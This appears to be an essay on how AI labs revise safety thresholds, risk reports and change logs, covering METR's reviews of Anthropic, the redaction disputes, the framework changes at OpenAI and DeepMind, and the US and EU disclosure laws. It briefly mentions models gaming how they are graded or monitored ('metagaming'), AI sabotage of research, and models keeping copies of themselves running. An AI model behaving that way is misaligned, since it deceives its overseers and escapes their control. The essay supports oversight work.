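METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because evidence since the release of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that the model could not do research in key fields. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It noted that it expected Anthropic to change the public version, and published one review of the report as first received and another covering the expected changes. In the second, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

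Publishing both reviews lets readers see what the reviewer objected to before the lab responded. If METR had published only the second review, the record could have omitted an error that METR found and Anthropic corrected. METR had also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators. Anthropic did so in August, by which time it had also updated its research threshold. Neither change proves that Anthropic was following METR's advice, but the expected corrections to the February report are harder to explain otherwise.

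### Who chooses the reviewers

Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the risk report is heavily redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. When it introduced version 3.0, Anthropic promised to appoint experts who know AI safety research well, have reason to be candid about the company and have no major conflicts of interest. It also promised to show them the report with few or no redactions.

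The November determination makes these rules more important, because Anthropic can no longer avoid a compulsory review by arguing that it is below the threshold on pace. But the company under review still picks the reviewer. A reviewer that writes an unfavourable report may not be invited back, and METR, which took no money, still depended on Anthropic for access. A lab could reduce this dependence by letting the trust choose from a list of qualified organisations, or by appointing each reviewer for several reports.

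The terms of a review matter as much as who carries it out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined a different part of the August report for METR. They based this lighter review only on the internal version of the report, without the data or interviews available to their colleagues. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication.

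Anthropic redacted nothing. After hearing the company's comments, METR made small changes, mostly to the wording, but didn't change its conclusions. A veto over publication can still do harm when nobody uses it, because reviewers who know that a lab could suppress their work may soften it in advance. Readers also can't tell how many reviews a lab has blocked. METR partly addressed this problem by disclosing the veto and what happened during the publication process.

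For the November work, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. These terms are better for readers than a veto, since the reviewer can tell them that evidence is missing. Yet this was the review from which Anthropic removed most of the important evidence. A reviewer who has spent eleven weeks with internal data could reveal far more confidential information than one who has seen only a report.

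METR expects its later engagements to have different terms from the October review. In September, Amodei had proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. The follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), reports that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies and has begun working with such evaluators. It also proposes requiring them by law, along with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Employee-like access would help with a weakness of the November assessment, in which METR had to know what to ask for, but it would not by itself give the evaluators more freedom to publish.

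### The case for and against the redactions

METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main report on the eleven weeks, that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

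Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers accelerate. This reason has some force, because if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would make the danger worse. The details are also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, as the company admits. A reader who sees only a gap cannot tell which concern caused it, and a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same explanation.

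The reason is much less convincing for the difference between the two versions of the August report. Nobody could speed up their research by learning that Anthropic considered a research acceleration of more than a factor of 2 plausible. Commentators were quoting that sentence by November 10, and Anthropic presumably cleared it for METR's review, so it can't have been too sensitive to publish. Anthropic could have included it in the public report in August. A lab could avoid such cases by separating its conclusions, including how sure it is of them, from the technical evidence, and allowing redactions only in the evidence.

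METR's evidence was also ambiguous. METR noted that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Outside experts might have read it differently. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one, which is a natural reading, but the public cannot test it. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

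Critics disagreed about how much this matters. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report. He praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, but he thinks Congress should see everything and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena the company. Brinsa worries more about delay, because if each model helps build the next, the months between an advance inside a lab and its disclosure may be the only time anyone could intervene.

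Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about METR's report. In a reply dated December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that withholding this material made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

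A parliamentary committee may be the wrong body to hold commercial secrets, but Anthropic has options between publishing everything and showing it to one evaluator. Anthropic already works with the UK AI Security Institute, which could read the full report and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. A second reader would not need eleven weeks, because METR has already gathered the evidence. METR and Anthropic could also agree to state whether each redacted item pointed towards more acceleration or less. This would reveal little about how Anthropic does its research, and readers could then judge whether the published figure of 1.9 was more likely too high or too low.

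## Change records, redefined thresholds and legal duties

Most people will not see the evidence that METR saw at Anthropic, so they have to follow a lab's risk judgments through its published documents, and they can weigh a revision only if they notice it. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep records of their changes. Readers can usually learn from these records that a text has changed and, briefly, why, but not whether the change altered the verdict on any model.

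### What the labs keep on record

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth since February 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log at the back. Anthropic also keeps the earlier versions on its website, along with redlines that mark the added and deleted words for most of the recent ones. The August risk report lists Anthropic's changes to the policy since the previous report in its introduction, between the summary of findings and the detailed assessments.

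In May 2026 this archive had no redline for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A redline would be of little use for a complete rewrite like 3.0, but version 2.1, from March 2025, was a short update with one change that readers could easily miss. Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It disclosed this in the change log under the heading "Iterative Commitment", after a sentence introducing a new promise to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

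Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also archives the goals the company has completed or substantially changed, with their original wording and target dates. One goal from February 2026 was to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined, by January 2027. Anthropic counted this as done on October 6, about five weeks before it announced that it had met its research threshold. The archive lets readers compare the result with the original goal. For instance, the goal covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison Anthropic describes used bug bounties against its biological filters, so a reader might ask about the chemical ones.

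OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a dated change log, which gained six entries in the four weeks after release. Some only announce appendices about related products. On September 9, six days after release, OpenAI reworded its claims about alignment. It explained which tests it had built after training the model, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also rewrote a section on metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored instead of doing the task, and removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion". Readers who hadn't saved the first version would find it hard to judge whether that was the real reason. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

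### What the logs leave out

The HealthBench entry gives the cause of the error but not the old scores, so readers cannot tell how large the error was or whether it had inflated the model's results. The alignment entries don't identify who thought the original claims were too strong, whether an outside critic, a reviewer or OpenAI's own staff. They also don't indicate whether anyone reconsidered the release after OpenAI softened the claims. A corrected health benchmark is no reason to reconsider a release, but OpenAI had listed better alignment among the most important things to know about the launch.

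OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those it published at launch. This is reasonable, since a comparison with the current version is more useful. But a reader who sees an old model's score change from one system card to the next can't tell whether OpenAI corrected a mistake, changed the test or tested a different version.

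Anthropic explains its reasoning well in its longer change-record entries but hardly at all in the shorter ones. In April 2026 it credited unnamed readers with noticing unclear language. In July it referred to issues that had "come up in discussion". The May entry on biological weapons is half a sentence long. These entries do not record whether Anthropic rechecked its earlier verdicts against the new wording.

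A more informative example is from October 2024, when Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. In the same update it extended the deadline to six months, saying the short one had led to rushed testing. Anthropic published the breach, the change and the reason together, so readers suspicious of a company doubling a deadline it had just missed could judge whether the reason was good enough. Other entries could reach this standard with a few extra lines giving the old text, the event that prompted the change, the role of the person who raised it, and the decisions that had relied on the old version.

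### Would the old wording have given a different verdict?

In the earlier example, Heron's maker changed its threshold in June to count only networks with human defenders, then announced in July that Heron had not crossed it. A change log would record the June edit but leave out what readers most need to know, that Heron, with twenty-two break-ins, might have crossed the old threshold.

A lab could close this gap by judging its current models under both wordings and publishing both answers. Heron's entry might then be "not crossed under the June definition, probably crossed under the March one". If the two answers agree, the edit makes no difference for now, and the lab can make it with little formality. If they differ, the old wording may have described the danger poorly, so the lab hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. But it should give readers a proper argument for the change, and it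 could keep the old safeguards on the affected models until an outsider has reviewed it.

The test can miss an edit that a lab makes a few months early because it foresees a problem, when no current model is near the threshold. The lab should therefore also apply both wordings to the model it expects to build next. The test also fails if the lab has stopped measuring the ability in question.

### Anthropic's changes of 2025 and 2026

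On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The old standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Sophisticated insiders are, roughly, employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any filters. Anthropic made the change in a footnote and called it a minor revision.

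Anthropic reasoned that the danger of chemical and biological weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak anyone could copy was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees would be able to steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For the research threshold, the concern was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that month that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it.

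The argument about weapons is plausible but not conclusive, because one employee who published the weights would give everybody a model without safeguards. The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic could have made the same argument at any point in the previous two years, but made it the week before the standard took effect. The test here applies to the safeguards rather than the model, and the change log doesn't show whether Anthropic's security in May 2025 would have met the old standard. If it would have, Anthropic could have ended the dispute by publishing that fact. Otherwise, Opus 4 may have launched on time only because of the footnote.

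A year later, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company documents, the old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom such a project would otherwise have to recruit. The model would have to help a team that might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs all the way from design to dissemination, and the weapon would have to be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

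Anthropic's change log gives the purpose as "to better track the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas reports that the company called the change a clarification. The new wording gives biologists a more definite question, whether a particular team could manage without its specialist, but it is also narrower. A model that let a team finish three years of work in one, but still need the specialist, could plausibly cross the old threshold and would not cross the new one. Mowshowitz considers the loss of a specialist bottleneck a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. The log entry doesn't include a verdict on any real model under the old wording, and Anthropic's February rating, "low" with substantial uncertainty, suggests that such a verdict would not have been obvious.

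The research threshold changed twice in 2026 after the February rewrite. Version 3.0 had referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified that the threshold referred to progress in what AI systems can do. It described the revision as mostly a clarification, but with "some substantive changes". The two readings could easily have produced different verdicts. If Kwa's estimate of the productivity gain is right, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July under the productivity reading, which it rejected.

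The July revision, in version 3.4, settled a subtler question, which an illustration in the policy helps to explain. Suppose that each year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years' progress is then an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and doubling the pace means achieving that in one year. Now suppose instead that other sources of progress weaken, so that the yearly gain would fall to threefold without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI is then doubling the pace, since a ninefold gain would take two years without it (3 × 3), yet progress is no faster than it used to be.

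Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and a steady trend might stay steady. The reasoning is sound, but a company in that position would depend on AI for half of its progress, which seems worth a separate threshold. The policy suggests that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible. The narrower wording did not protect Anthropic from an unwelcome finding for long, because the company determined in November, as Zinner reported, that it had met the threshold anyway.

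### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion, the ability to change what people believe, from the risk categories on which it rated its models. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five criteria for the risks OpenAI would track. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion failed. It planned to address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

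Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the removal of persuasion from the framework. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people detect manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies dropping risks from their frameworks just as their models seem to be getting closer to posing them. A safety researcher at another organisation defended OpenAI, pointing out that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is generally scathing about the company but also accepts the removal.

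Under the old framework, OpenAI would not release a model it rated above "medium", and it had rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion two months earlier. The old wording would therefore have allowed GPT-4.5, but the next model might have been close to the limit. Readers of the framework can't find out, because OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion and so doesn't rate it. European regulators may know more, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies have to assess.

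The other disputed change was the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI presented it as a response to shifts in the field and attached the conditions described earlier, such as staying more protective than the rival. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, wrote in a LinkedIn message that OpenAI was signalling that nothing it says about AI safety is "carved in stone". The blog post takes the opposite view, though without trusting OpenAI to stay more protective, and argues that such a clause makes it easier for a company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. In the model of the bar, the clause lowers *C*, and like the end of Anthropic's pause, it may encourage honesty while weakening the constraint on the company. By the test, the clause changed no verdict in April 2025, since OpenAI had not invoked it.

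OpenAI's announcement did not mention every change. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. In the old framework, OpenAI had also promised that independent third parties would audit the results. Under the new one, outsiders evaluate a model only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. The blog post calls this "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had not kept the original promise. That may be fair, but a company that writes its own summary of changes will be tempted to feature the improvements, whereas a full redline would show every change.

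The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework omitted two thresholds that were in the original of May 2024. One was for models that could acquire resources and keep copies of themselves running, and the other was for models that could help experts develop new biological threats. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies had access to much the same research but disagreed about whether this risk belonged in a safety framework, which suggests that neither decision followed directly from the evidence.

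### What the law requires

Until 2026, no American law required a lab to explain such changes. California's SB 53 now does, and New York's RAISE Act will from January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Mayer Brown (2025) summarises California's rules on updating a framework, which New York copied closely in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

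| | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | At least once a year, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| Change to the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Log how and why it changed, with a version number and date |
| Report on a model | Publish by the time of release, and again for a substantially modified version | Send to the EU's AI Office, and update if the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined |
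| Misleading statements | Forbidden, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances | Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine companies that give it misleading information |

Under the state laws, a lab that rewrites a threshold must justify the new text, but neither law requires it to justify a changed judgment about whether a model has crossed the existing threshold. The next report is due only when the lab releases a new or substantially modified model. New York lets a company amend its report of a safety incident when it learns more, but does not require it to.

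Labs also have some freedom to decide when they must justify a change. New York's bill defines sixteen terms but not "material modification", so a lab that regards its new wording as a clarification may conclude that it doesn't have to justify it. Anthropic also leaves the specific requirements of SB 53 to separate compliance documents, so an edit to its Responsible Scaling Policy might not count as a change to the framework that the law covers. If it doesn't, Anthropic's change log for the policy is voluntary. The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid, because it covers what a developer states about catastrophic risk in any document. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that in California it also covers a large developer's statements about whether it is following its framework.

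Two of New York's less prominent rules could help with revision. A framework must describe how the company will revisit it, including "any criteria that trigger updates". This amounts to a legal duty to publish reopening conditions, although the company can choose undemanding ones. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal models every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. These summaries are confidential, so only officials could use them to spot a judgment that had changed without public notice.

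Both states allow companies to redact what they publish. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a company to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. An investigator who suspects that a lab misstated a risk will therefore have the original to compare with the public version.

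The EU code comes closest to requiring labs to correct a verdict. A company must explain in its report why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If it has good reason to think the explanation has been seriously weakened, it must update the report and log the change. If Anthropic had known in February 2026 that its biological filters were off on the contractor platforms, this rule would have given it a reason to correct its rating once it understood the problem, without waiting for the next scheduled report. However, the full reports go to regulators. Companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

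### Does liability encourage correction or vague wording?

The state laws penalise false statements more clearly than outdated ones. Suppose Heron's maker honestly announces "not crossed" in March and finds the software fault in May. The exemption for good faith probably protects the March statement, and neither state law expressly requires the lab to withdraw it. But if the lab repeats the statement in July, it can no longer claim to believe the evidence behind it. The lab is therefore fairly safe only while it stays silent, and a lab that publishes regular reports can't stay silent for long. This may be the best legal argument for a reporting schedule. Anthropic would have struggled to defend repeating its "very low" rating for known chemical and biological weapons after the eleven months without filters that The Next Web reported. It corrected the rating instead. The law gave it a reason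 to do so, though there is no sign that this prompted the correction.

Lawyers can also reduce legal risk by choosing vaguer words. If a lab publishes that the chance of a catastrophe is under 1%, a prosecutor could point to an internal estimate of 5% as a contradiction. A published rating of "low" would be consistent with both numbers. American courts tend to treat vague optimism in company statements as "puffery" that no reasonable investor relies on, while a specific false figure can support a lawsuit. A vague rating is also easier to maintain, because no later finding clearly contradicts it. The blog post on OpenAI's framework similarly criticizes the promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk as too loose to amount to much of a commitment.

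The fines are too small to have much effect in either direction. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Lawsuits by investors or victims could cost far more. Anthropic updated its judgment on research acceleration twice in about two weeks while it was selling shares. This suggests that liability can speed up a correction when the stakes are high and the company clearly has to keep a document accurate.

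Legislators could make correction more attractive without raising the fines. They could treat a prompt, public correction as evidence of good faith, and require labs to support any rating with a rough probability, so that "low" has a clear meaning. American courts already apply a similar principle to repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, someone suing a company generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the company was negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. The rule probably wouldn't protect a corrected risk rating, since courts have often declined to apply it to reports written after an accident. Any new protection would need a limit, or labs could publish optimistic ratings and correct them once they had sold the model. It could cover only corrections that a lab makes before anyone else exposes the error, and only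 if the lab had kept a record of why it believed the original rating.
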